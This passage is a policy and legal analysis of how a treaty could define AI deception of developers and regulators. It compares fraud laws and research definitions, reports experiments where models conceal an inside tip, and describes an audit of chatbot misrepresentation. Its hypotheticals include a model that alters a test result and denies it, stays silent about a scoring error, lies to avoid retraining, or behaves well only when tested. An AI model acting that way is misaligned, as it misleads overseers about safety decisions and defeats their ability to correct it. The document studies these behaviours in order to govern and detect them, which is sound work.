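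Attribution is more useful when the developer passes the altered result to a regulator or customer. The developer would then be making a knowingly false statement even though no employee knew it was false. That protects the regulator, but it punishes a careful developer as severely as a dishonest one.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes the underlying difficulty as an information problem that economists have long studied, in which agents know more than the people they work for. The usual solutions are to give agents better incentives, monitor them or enforce rules against them. Kolt argues that these may fail with AI agents that work at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. A company may therefore be responsible for a system that it cannot effectively supervise.

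Sometimes there may be no company either. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that the law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, but always through human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no identifiable human in that role.

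### Judging companies by an objective standard

Another approach is to stop looking for intent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so rules requiring intent could give companies that use these programs immunity. They propose that the law should, where necessary, presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that the people who design, maintain and use an AI program should have to take reasonable care in cases where a human would be liable only for acting purposefully, knowingly or recklessly.

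One argument against requiring intent for AI programs is that the usual reasons for requiring it do not apply to them. The law demands proof of a guilty mind mainly to protect human liberty and to avoid deterring people from innocent or valuable activities. For example, American public figures who sue for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth, because a stricter rule might discourage public debate. An AI program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself for fear of a lawsuit.

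Suppose a user asks a chatbot to list somebody's crimes and it invents several. Ayres and Balkin compare the chatbot to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it does not research and check sources as a journalist should. A court would then examine how the developer chose the training data, whether it tested the model and filtered harmful output, and whether it responded to new problems. A warning to users would not excuse poor design.

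A duty of care suits AI oversight because a regulator can inspect a developer's precautions without deciding what its model intended. It also avoids the problem of the company being the victim, since the duty protects the public from the released model.

However, the people who build AI systems do have liberty to protect, and liability can discourage them. The proposal could also treat companies more harshly for using software than for employing people. In England, a salesman does not commit deceit if he carelessly says something false but honestly believes it. If a chatbot replaced him, the company could be liable for carelessness under a rule that otherwise requires dishonesty. Ayres and Balkin's principle is that nobody should get a *reduced* duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human, but this does not by itself justify a higher duty. A higher duty is easier to defend as a basis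 for compensation or as a licence condition than as grounds for a prison sentence.

The more basic objection is that effect-based rules also cover honest mistakes. If a model misreads a log and reports two failed tests instead of twelve, its developer is left with the same false belief as if the model had lied. A standard of reasonable care protects a careful developer from liability, much as foreseeability limits the EU's effect-based rule. But it does not distinguish the misreading from a lie, and the two need different remedies. Better training data might prevent the misreading, but catching a model that hides failures whenever doing so helps it requires tests designed to expose that pattern.

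### How AI researchers define deception

Researchers have tried to make this distinction from a system's behaviour, without assuming it has a human-like mind. Their definitions differ in what they require beyond a false belief.

The broadest definition of AI deception comes from Peter Park and colleagues, who define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. Shkolnikov (2026) says in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that this definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals. It covers bluffing at poker and telling users what they want to hear. That breadth makes it useful for listing risks, but it does not explain why a system produced a particular falsehood.

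Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, borrow from the study of animal signals. One of their senior advisers is Andrew Yao, who also signed the Beijing statement. In their account, a "signaler" sends a signal to a "receiver", who forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if:

- the receiver's action actually or potentially benefits the signaler;
- the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief; and
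- that belief conflicts with the signaler's own.

Both the false-answer and silence cases could qualify, because the signal can be silence and the benefit can be continued use or a good evaluation. Oddly, the receiver's belief does not have to be false. If a model's records wrongly showed that it had altered a test, and the model denied it, a developer who believed the denial could count as deceived even though the denial was true.

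*AI Deception* excludes mere errors by looking for three signs of strategy. The falsehood becomes more likely as its benefit to the system grows, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably affects what the receiver does. An investigator can test for each of these. But requiring recurrence would exclude a single lie, as the word "consistently" in the Beijing red line might.

Francis Ward and colleagues proposed a definition closer to fraud law in 2023. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate its three conditions. System S deceives target T about a claim if:

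1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the claim, and it is false; and
3. S does not believe the claim.

"Belief" and "intention" have special meanings here. A system believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the claim to be false. It causes an outcome intentionally if another course of action would have suited it just as well if the outcome had been certain to happen anyway.

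*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the conditions with a simple game. One player is either weak or strong. The opponent wants to attack only a weak player but cannot see which type it faces. A weak player deceives the opponent if it behaves so that the opponent takes it for strong and holds back. It chose that behaviour to prevent the attack, and it does not act as though it were strong when the opponent's response makes no difference.

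### The false answer and the silence under Ward's conditions

In the false-answer case, the claim is "the test result is genuine". In the silence case, where the model does not mention the error it found, the claim is "the safety score is right". The table shows evidence that would support each of Ward's conditions.

| Condition | False answer | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer believes a false claim | She approves the release but would have stopped it had she seen the alteration | She releases the model but would have waited had she seen the error |
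| The model does not believe the claim | It uses the original result when another task requires the true figure | It uses the corrected score in its own calculations |
| The model intentionally causes the decision | It admits the alteration when the release no longer depends on its answer | It mentions the error when the release is already settled |

Investigators could test intention by running the model repeatedly. Suppose it denies altering the result in 90 of 100 runs when the release depends on the answer, but in only 10 of 100 when the developer has already decided to release it. That would be strong evidence that it denied the alteration to get the release approved. If it denied the alteration equally often in both situations, the denial would need another explanation.

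Investigators would also have to test the right decision. A model might lie to avoid retraining and be indifferent to the release. It would still have intentionally caused the decision not to retrain it, but a test that varied only the release would not detect this. Unlike England's Fraud Act, Ward's definition does not require the decision to involve money.

In the silence case, whether the model deceived depends on why it said nothing. A model that was busy with another task and had no instruction to report errors might have stayed silent even if the release had been certain. In that case its silence would not be deception, even though it had detected the error. If the model stayed silent only when disclosure would have delayed the release, its silence would meet Ward's conditions for deception. Ward's definition does not require a legal duty to speak, so it is closer to French law than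 to German or English law.

A system can meet the condition of not believing the claim without believing the opposite. A model does not believe its answer in Ward's sense if it answers "no" without using any record of its actions and would answer "no" whatever it had done. This resembles recklessness in *Derry v Peek*. Because hallucinations can also meet this condition, it is mainly the intention condition that must exclude them.

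Because belief depends only on behaviour, a machine can also be the victim of deception, unlike in German fraud law. If an automated monitor approves a report it would otherwise have rejected, it "believes" the report.

### Several explanations for the same falsehood

Shkolnikov objects that researchers often infer a deceptive mechanism from behaviour that has other explanations. For example, a program might toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it would trade and deny having done so. This would look like a cover-up, even though the denial resulted from a coin toss and not from any aim to mislead.

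Language models contain a similar element of chance. They score possible next words and often select one at random, giving higher-scoring words better odds. Shkolnikov gave two open-weight models (models whose internal numbers are public), Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a factual record and asked a yes-or-no question about it. Where the settings allowed a false answer at all, about one answer in five was false, including some for which the model had scored the true answer higher. A single false denial could therefore be due to chance.

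A model can also favour a false answer because it is mistaken. To test whether the aim was to mislead, Shkolnikov used a fictional trading system that had received an inside tip. A manager, Amy, asked whether it had received non-public information. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy had not yet heard about it than when she had, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This suggests that the opportunity to mislead her influenced the answer.

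However, the size of the effect depended heavily on the question's phrasing. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. A follow-up on the wording used to describe Amy's beliefs was inconclusive. A court should therefore see the effect under several phrasings before treating it as proof of intent.

A model's later explanation of its behaviour is poor evidence of its intent. When Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE", their later answers about the choice were spread across all ten, because there was no particular choice to remember. When the experiment had fixed the secret choice, the models assigned it about 99.9 per cent of their answer probability. A developer who asks a model a week later why it denied altering a test may likewise get a reason that the model has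 just made up. Reasoning written before the denial is better evidence, though *AI Deception* notes that it is uncertain whether such reasoning reveals genuine intention.

Shkolnikov also found that when the models already had a goal and a motive to conceal the tip, spelling out the tactic of concealment raised their preference for it by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov knows of no experiment showing that a deceptive goal originated in a model rather than in its instructions or training.

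In law, the origin of the tactic matters less for whether the system deceived than for who should answer for the lie. A clerk who lies on his manager's orders is still lying, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system. The obvious defendant is the operator if its instructions supplied the tactic, or the developer if the tactic came from training.

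Courts already face the other uncertainties with people, whose intent they usually infer from circumstantial evidence because they cannot observe it directly. An investigator can recreate the situation for an AI system, change one fact and see whether it still lies, which is impossible with a human suspect. This test works only if the developer has kept the same version of the model, its instructions and its settings, and lets the investigator use them.

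## Which wording a treaty could adopt

No existing definition clearly covers all four test cases. The table compares the main definitions. For those that require a guilty person, the table assumes, as before, that a rule of attribution supplies one and that the law treats a deceived developer as separate from its own model.

| Definition | False answer | Silence | Changed conduct | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
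| Beijing red line | Perhaps not "consistent" | Only if silence can cause a mistake | Yes, for the listed dangers | No |
| French dol | No (no contract) | No (no contract) | No (no contract) | Yes |
| German section 263 | No (no financial loss) | No (no duty to speak) | No (no financial loss) | Only if the goods were worth over $90,000 |
| English deceit | No loss so far | No (no statement) | No (no loss to the regulator) | Yes |
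| Fraud Act 2006 | Only with a financial aim | No (no duty to speak) | Possible if the developer knew | Yes |
| US wire fraud | No (no property) | No (no property) | No (no property) | Probably |
| Indian cheating | Probably | Only with a financial aim | Uncertain | Yes |
| UN Article 13(c) | No loss so far | No loss so far | No loss so far | Only if the seller suffered a loss |
| EU AI Act | Not before release | Not before release | Possible after release | Only if the harm is significant |
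| California SB 53 (reporting only) | If it shows a greater catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Only if the developer was deceived too | No |

All of these definitions concern a false impression, actual or intended, about a fact that bears on somebody's decision, but they differ on silence, actual error, loss and state of mind. French law treats deliberate silence like a lie, while most of the others require a duty to disclose or do not mention silence. German fraud requires that someone believed something false, but the English Fraud Act can apply even if nobody did. Deceit and the UN convention require a loss, but dol does not. The fraud laws all require a guilty state of mind, whereas the Beijing red line and the EU ban can apply without one.

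Fraud laws handle the money case best, so a treaty on deceiving overseers could leave that case to them. The treaty would most need new wording for silence, which no definition in the table clearly covers, and for changed conduct.

### Deception in existing draft treaties

Several groups have drafted or outlined AI treaties. One of the most detailed texts, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and would create an international agency to enforce the ban. None of its fifteen articles defines or forbids deception by an AI system.

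The provisions closest to a ban on AI deception concern deception by people and governments. Article X forbids states from using "deliberate concealment measures" against satellites and other means of verification. It also protects whistleblowers who report falsified declarations. Article IV allows the agency to pause a training run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Lying to evaluators could well count, but the draft does not define the phrase.

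The omission fits the draft's strategy of limiting computing power instead of relying on test results. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and a model could not get around that limit by lying, because somebody else counts the operations. But under Article XIII the agency may also test permitted models to decide whether the limits need revising. A model that hid its abilities during those tests could lead the agency to keep a limit that was too high.

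*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti helped to draft, also relies mainly on limiting computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) relies more on testing. It proposes audits of models above a computing threshold and would let a network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. An audit regime like this would most need a deception clause.

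The clause could also stand alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a scholarly version of the MIRI draft, the drafters say they expect separate agreements to cover different parts of their text.

Campaigners have come closer to a ban on deception, but mostly to protect other people. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines give the example of systems that trick users into believing they are talking to a human, according to Briefly's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*. At the Athens Roundtable, experts named models that behave differently when observed as an unacceptable risk. But the corresponding red line recorded by The Future Society bans only hidden communication that lets a system coordinate with other systems or unauthorised people.

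Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN in September 2026 that states should explore a framework convention on AI safeguards. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he wanted rules that people everywhere understand in the same way, like traffic lights. "Deception" has no shared meaning, so the treaty would have to define it.

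### Four candidate clauses

The clauses below are illustrations and do not come from any government or campaign. In them, an "overseer" is a developer, evaluator or regulator who decides what an AI system may do, and a "safety decision" is a decision about whether or how anyone may release or use the system.

Clause A follows French contract law:

> No person may, directly or through an AI system, obtain a safety decision from an overseer by scheming or lies, or by intentionally concealing information the person knows is decisive for the overseer.

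Clause B follows the German chain from deception to loss, but replaces the financial loss with a wrong safety decision, meaning one that the applicable safety rules would have forbidden on the true facts:

> No person may, directly or through an AI system, intentionally mislead an overseer about a fact, by an express or implied false statement or by silence in breach of a legal duty to disclose, if the overseer's mistake leads to a wrong safety decision.

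Clause C is Article 13(c) of the UN cybercrime convention without its property elements:

> No person may, intentionally and without right, deceive somebody about facts through an AI system and so cause them to do or omit to do anything they would not otherwise do or omit.

Clause D is based on effects and places the duties on developers:

> From the first safety test onwards, a developer must take reasonable steps to stop its AI system from giving an overseer a materially false impression of the system's behaviour or abilities. This duty covers impressions given by statement, silence or conduct, whether or not anyone intended them. The developer may not release the system without evidence that those steps work, and must correct and report any such impression it discovers.

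The next table shows how the clauses apply to the four cases. As a control, it also includes the earlier example of an honest error, in which a model misreads a log and reports two failed tests instead of twelve.

| Facts | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C | Clause D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | Yes | If the true result would have blocked release | Yes | Yes |
| Silence | Yes, if deliberate | Only with a duty to disclose | Uncertain | Yes |
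| Changed conduct | Yes, if deliberate | If the licence application implied that tested behaviour was typical | Only if conduct alone can deceive | Yes |
| Money | No | No | Yes | No |
| Honest error | No | No | No | Yes, but a careful developer need only correct and report it |

If the answer under clause D is "yes", the developer's duties apply, though a careful developer may already have fulfilled them. Clause D is also the only clause that works without a rule of attribution.

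### Arguments for and against each clause

Clause A works best in the silence case, because deliberate silence breaches it even if no statute required disclosure.

The word "decisive" would be hard to apply. A model may come across hundreds of small anomalies during a long evaluation, and a court would have to decide afterwards which of them mattered to a particular overseer. Defendants could not easily predict what the court would decide. A regulator could largely solve this by publishing a list of facts it treats as decisive, such as failed tests and known scoring errors. But silence about a danger nobody had thought to list might then fall outside the ban.

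Clause B is the easiest to break down into facts a prosecutor can prove. If a model denies altering a test result, and the true result would have blocked its release, each step from the lie to the wrong decision is clear. But some alarming lies do not lead to a wrong decision. Suppose the pass mark is 80, and a model changes its score from 85 to 95 and then denies it. A developer who believes the denial and releases the model has still made the right decision, because the true score was a pass.

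Safety rules could close this gap by treating every altered test as invalid, whatever the true score. Releasing the model on the basis of an altered test would then always be a wrong decision, and the false denial would breach clause B.

Many governments have already accepted most of the wording of Clause C, and it is the only clause that covers the money case. But without the property elements it also covers trivial lies, so it would have to be limited to safety decisions. That limit would exclude the money case, which most of the fraud laws compared here already cover.

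The limited clause should also define "otherwise." An overseer needs protection if she would have decided differently knowing the truth, even if she would have made the same decision had the model said nothing.

Clause D is strongest where the developer did not know about the problem. If a model behaves well only during tests, clauses A, B and C depend on treating the model's knowledge as somebody's intent, while clause D requires the developer to have looked for the problem. The main objection to clause D is that it treats misreading a log the same way as lying. That matters much less if the consequence is a duty to correct the figure and report it. Clause D does not punish a careful developer for such an error, which would be unfair.

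The clause also creates an incentive to make models vague. A model that attaches a warning to every sentence rarely gives a false impression, but it gives overseers little useful information. Evaluators would need to check that the model answers plainly when it has the evidence.

Like the UN wording, clauses A, B and C have the weakness that nobody breaches them until an overseer has acted on a false impression. Making attempted deception a crime would help, but only if prosecutors could prove intent.

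A better solution is to end clause B with the false statement or the unlawful silence, so that prosecutors would no longer have to prove a mistake or a wrong decision. The clause should be kept narrow by applying it only to facts that a regulator had designated in advance, as Germany's subsidy fraud offence does.

### Whether a model can have a duty to speak

Clause B covers silence only if somebody had a legal duty to disclose. A model cannot owe that duty because it is not a legal person, but its developer can owe it and build the model to carry it out. The developer might instruct the model, "Tell the overseer about any error you find in a safety result, even if nobody asks."

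*Treaty-Following AI* develops a similar idea for governments. States would design their AI agents to obey instructions except where doing so would breach a chosen treaty. The treaty would constrain the agents technically without giving them legal duties of their own. The paper argues that international law should treat the agents' actions as those of the state that deploys them. But it does not address agents deployed by private companies, which build most of the models that overseers need to test.

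Developers know best how to phrase such an instruction, but they should not decide what their own models must reveal. The treaty could create the general duty and leave national regulators to list the facts that models must disclose. Each developer would then have to turn the list into instructions and show that its model follows them.

Planting known errors in the material a model works on can show whether it reports the errors it finds. If a developer plants 100 scoring errors, and the model finds 95 but reports only 60, the regulator knows it left out 35. This is better evidence than the model's own assurance that it reports everything, but it is not conclusive, because a model that recognises planted errors might report those and omit real ones.

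*Treaty-Following AI* also warns that agents may exploit loopholes in treaties. A model trained on a list of facts to disclose might learn to disclose only those facts. A general duty to answer overseers' questions truthfully would limit the damage, because overseers could ask about matters the list omitted.

### Measuring deception without intent

Clause D depends on whether evaluators can consistently recognise a "materially false impression". *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, August 2026) presents an audit method from Microsoft researchers that offers some evidence. The method measures what the paper calls material conversational misrepresentation. Like clause D, the paper's definition does not require intent and includes omissions that create a false impression.

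The method compares a model's statements with a "reference basis", the documents, records and facts that the auditors treat as true. A statement fails if it conflicts with that basis or claims more certainty than the basis supports. The error must also be material, meaning that correcting it could plausibly change what the user understands, relies on or decides. Fiction and role-play do not count.

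The researchers chose six kinds of misrepresentation, including invented evidence and a model's false claims about its own actions. They combined each kind with four situations, such as a user who starts from a false premise or one who asks for an official account. With five scenarios for each combination, there were 120 test cases.

In each case, xAI's model Grok 4.3 played the user in a conversation of up to six turns with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Another copy of GPT-5.5 then scored the conversation on ten criteria. A conversation passed only if it met every criterion that applied.

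GPT-5.5 passed in 82 per cent of conversations. When the same judge scored the same conversations five more times, the rate stayed between 81 and 83 per cent. New conversations based on the same scenarios gave rates between 82 and 87 per cent. By this measure the method is fairly repeatable.

Changing the judge had a much larger effect. Fogliato and colleagues tested three models and had each of them judge the results. The table shows the percentage of conversations that passed.

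| Judge | Pass rate of GPT-5.5 | Pass rate of Opus 4.7 | Pass rate of Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

A rule requiring a 90 per cent pass rate would admit all three models under one judge and none under another. The ranking also depends on the judge, as GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 each come first when acting as judge.

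Two graders can also give similar totals while disagreeing about individual conversations. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave GPT-5.5 almost the same pass rate, but of the 36 conversations that at least one of them failed, both failed only 10. Opus 4.7 more often flagged small concessions under pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors. They still disagreed when a single question about deception replaced the ten criteria.

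The pass rate also depended on the standard of proof. About 80 per cent of conversations passed when the judge was told to fail them on any plausible evidence, and more than 90 per cent passed when it was told to require clear and direct evidence and to resolve doubts in the model's favour. The first standard resembles that of a cautious licensing decision, and the second resembles that of a criminal trial. A treaty that used one definition for both purposes would therefore need to specify how much evidence each requires.

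Adding criteria can make a model look worse even if its behaviour stays the same. If a judge wrongly fails each of *k* applicable criteria with probability *α*, and the mistakes are independent, then:

chance of wrongly failing an honest conversation = 1 − (1 − *α*)^*k*

With ten criteria and a 2 per cent error rate, a completely honest model would fail about 18 per cent of the time and pass only 82 per cent. This happens to match GPT-5.5's result, but doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was honest. Fogliato and colleagues present the formula as a simple model and did not measure how often their judges were wrong.

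The audit would suit the false-answer case well. The test log would be the reference basis, and the model's denial would be a false claim about its own actions. The audit would probably miss the silence case, because the method scores conversations and nobody asked the model about its score. Changed conduct is an even harder problem, since a model that recognises the audit might behave better only until the audit ends.

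The audit also measured deception of ordinary chatbot users in invented scenarios, so its rates do not show how often models mislead overseers in practice. Its results support using such audits to decide which conversations people should investigate. But replacing one reasonable judge with another can move the figure by more than thirty points, so the audit is too imprecise to justify fining a developer because its model fell two points below a threshold.

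### What evidence a tribunal could obtain

Each clause requires different evidence. To apply clause A, a tribunal needs evidence of what information the model had and why it did not disclose it. That evidence would probably come from the model's written reasoning and repeated runs of the same version. Clause B as first drafted also requires evidence of what the overseer believed and which rules governed her decision. Much of the evidence for clause D consists of the developer's documents, such as test plans, incident records and decisions about release.

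This favours clause D. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that frontier AI development can be constrained in ways outsiders can verify and independently audit. Nobody has yet found an equally reliable way to inspect a model's aims.

A national court can order a developer within its territory to hand over records. An international tribunal would usually need the developer's government to cooperate, and that government might refuse in order to protect military or commercial secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes this as a familiar problem in arms control, where information that proves compliance can also reveal valuable secrets.

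In the 1963 negotiations on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspection.

Governments might agree to limit computing power but drop a deception clause because verifying it would be too intrusive. Counting the chips in a data centre reveals relatively little about how a company trains its models, but investigating a lie may require access to the model, its instructions and its private reasoning.

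Daley discusses monitoring training runs by having companies keep tamper-evident records, sending limited reports to a jointly governed secretariat, and giving inspectors controlled access if something looks wrong. The inspections could follow the MIRI draft, under which officials of the international agency would test models at monitored sites. Other governments might receive only a summary of the results. A summary could be enough to suspend a licence, but a criminal defendant would need to challenge the full evidence, including the audit's choice of judge if the prosecution relied on an audit like ASSERT.

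Participants at the Athens Roundtable proposed that developers make tamper-proof commitments about their systems before deployment. One method is to publish a digital fingerprint of a test log, a short code that changes if anybody edits the log. In the false-answer case, if the developer takes the fingerprint after the model has altered the result, the fingerprint will match the false version, so the testing equipment should create it before the model has any access to the log.

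Records may still go missing. The MIRI draft has an unusual rule that requires the agency to assume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the permitted limits is aiming at superintelligence. A deception treaty could include a milder version, under which a regulator assumes that a developer who failed to keep the required records took no reasonable precautions. This would be acceptable in a licensing decision, where the developer already has to demonstrate safety, but in a criminal trial it would come close to making defendants prove their innocence.

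### Matching each clause to a duty

A treaty could require states to punish people who use AI to deceive overseers, to bar deceptive systems from use, or to make developers report incidents. A single definition of deception would work poorly for all three duties.

Punishment requires the most precise wording. "Materially false impression" is too vague, given that two AI judges using ten written criteria agreed on fewer than a third of the conversations that at least one of them marked as failing. The best candidate is the shortened version of clause B, which would make it a crime to intentionally give an overseer false information about a designated fact, or to withhold such a fact in breach of a written duty.

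This offence would not cover every test case. If a model lies to its developer and no human knows, there is nobody to convict. If a manager later discovers the lie and sends the false result to a regulator anyway, the manager commits the offence. States that punish companies could also prosecute the company. Attributing the model's knowledge to a manager to obtain a conviction would weaken the link between punishment and blame.

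Clause D is much more suitable for a ban on deceptive systems. A regulator can suspend a dangerous product without first finding a culprit. It could refuse a licence if a model repeatedly hid planted errors or behaved differently whenever it recognised a test, even if the reason was unclear. The developer would then have to find the cause or show that the behaviour did not affect safety.

Clause A could support a narrower power to withdraw decisions. If a developer deliberately concealed a decisive fact to get a licence, the regulator should be able to cancel the licence without showing that the system caused harm. A disputed licence can go to an administrative court, which can tolerate a word like "decisive" more easily than a criminal court.

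A reporting duty should have the lowest threshold. Under clause D, a developer must report a false impression once it discovers one, but it might spend months arguing that it has not yet discovered anything for certain. The duty should apply as soon as there are reasonable grounds for suspicion. It should also cover honest errors, because a developer often cannot tell at first whether a false answer was a mistake.

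A reporting duty would still need limits. If a developer ran 10,000 conversations designed to provoke misrepresentation, and 18 per cent failed, as in the first ASSERT audit of GPT-5.5, it would have 1,800 incidents to report. A regulator would learn little from most of them. The treaty could require individual reports only for false impressions that reached an overseer making a real safety decision, and a periodic summary of the rest. A report should not count as an admission of guilt, or developers would have a reason to stop looking for incidents.

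Clause C suits these duties least. However, its familiar wording may be easier to negotiate, and a version limited to safety decisions could be a fallback if states rejected the idea of designated facts.

### A common core with national additions

Countries might find it easier to agree on a short shared definition that each could add to. It could read, "AI deception means giving an overseer a false impression of a fact that matters to a safety decision." A country with a French legal tradition might also count deliberate silence about any decisive fact, while one with a German tradition might require that the false impression lead to a wrong decision.

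The effect of a country's additions to the core ban depends on whether they widen or narrow it. The core covers the false denial by the model that changed its score from 85 to 95 when the pass mark was 80. But unless it treats altered tests as invalid, a country that bans only lies that lead to a wrong decision could permit that denial, because the model had already passed. A developer could then move its testing there, and other countries would receive a model that had lied without breaking any rule.

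States should therefore be free to widen the core, but not to narrow it, in rules on barring systems and reporting incidents. For criminal punishment, however, they should be able to add a requirement of intent, because the core also covers the honest error in the control case.

The core clearly covers the false answer, and it also covers changed conduct, since conduct can give a false impression. Whether it covers silence would still depend on each country's approach, so the treaty itself should create a duty to disclose designated facts.

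PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, observed that the need to accommodate diverse legal traditions had left the draft of the Council's AI convention with "very general and abstract provisions". Such provisions may be tolerable in a statement of principles, but a definition that leads to prosecutions or withdrawn licences must be more specific.

Recent talks on AI weapons provide a harsher warning. On the last day of a negotiating session in Geneva in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats pushed to remove a requirement that such weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua report based on the Washington Post, adds that each side brought about ten lawyers and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

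In November, a conference on the same subject failed to start treaty negotiations because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status is unsettled.

Weapons talks are an imperfect comparison, because governments there were discussing limits on their own armed forces. A ban on deceiving overseers would protect governments as well as restrict them, since their regulators are among the potential victims. Even so, if the treaty required consensus, one country could remove silence or changed conduct from the definition at the last moment. Drafters who wanted to keep both should put them in the core definition rather than in a later list of examples.

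The technical details could go in a separate protocol. In a paper for CIGI, a Canadian think tank, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues propose a framework convention with supporting protocols, including one on AI safety. In a similar structure, the convention would contain the core definition and the duties, while a protocol would set out the minimum list of designated facts, the records that developers must keep and the approved test methods.

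That list would have to change as models improve. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the international agency could change certain technical limits immediately in an emergency, but the changes would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's council approved them. A deception treaty could use the same procedure for licences and incident reports. For criminal offences, a newly designated fact should count in each state only for statements made after that state has published it in its own law.
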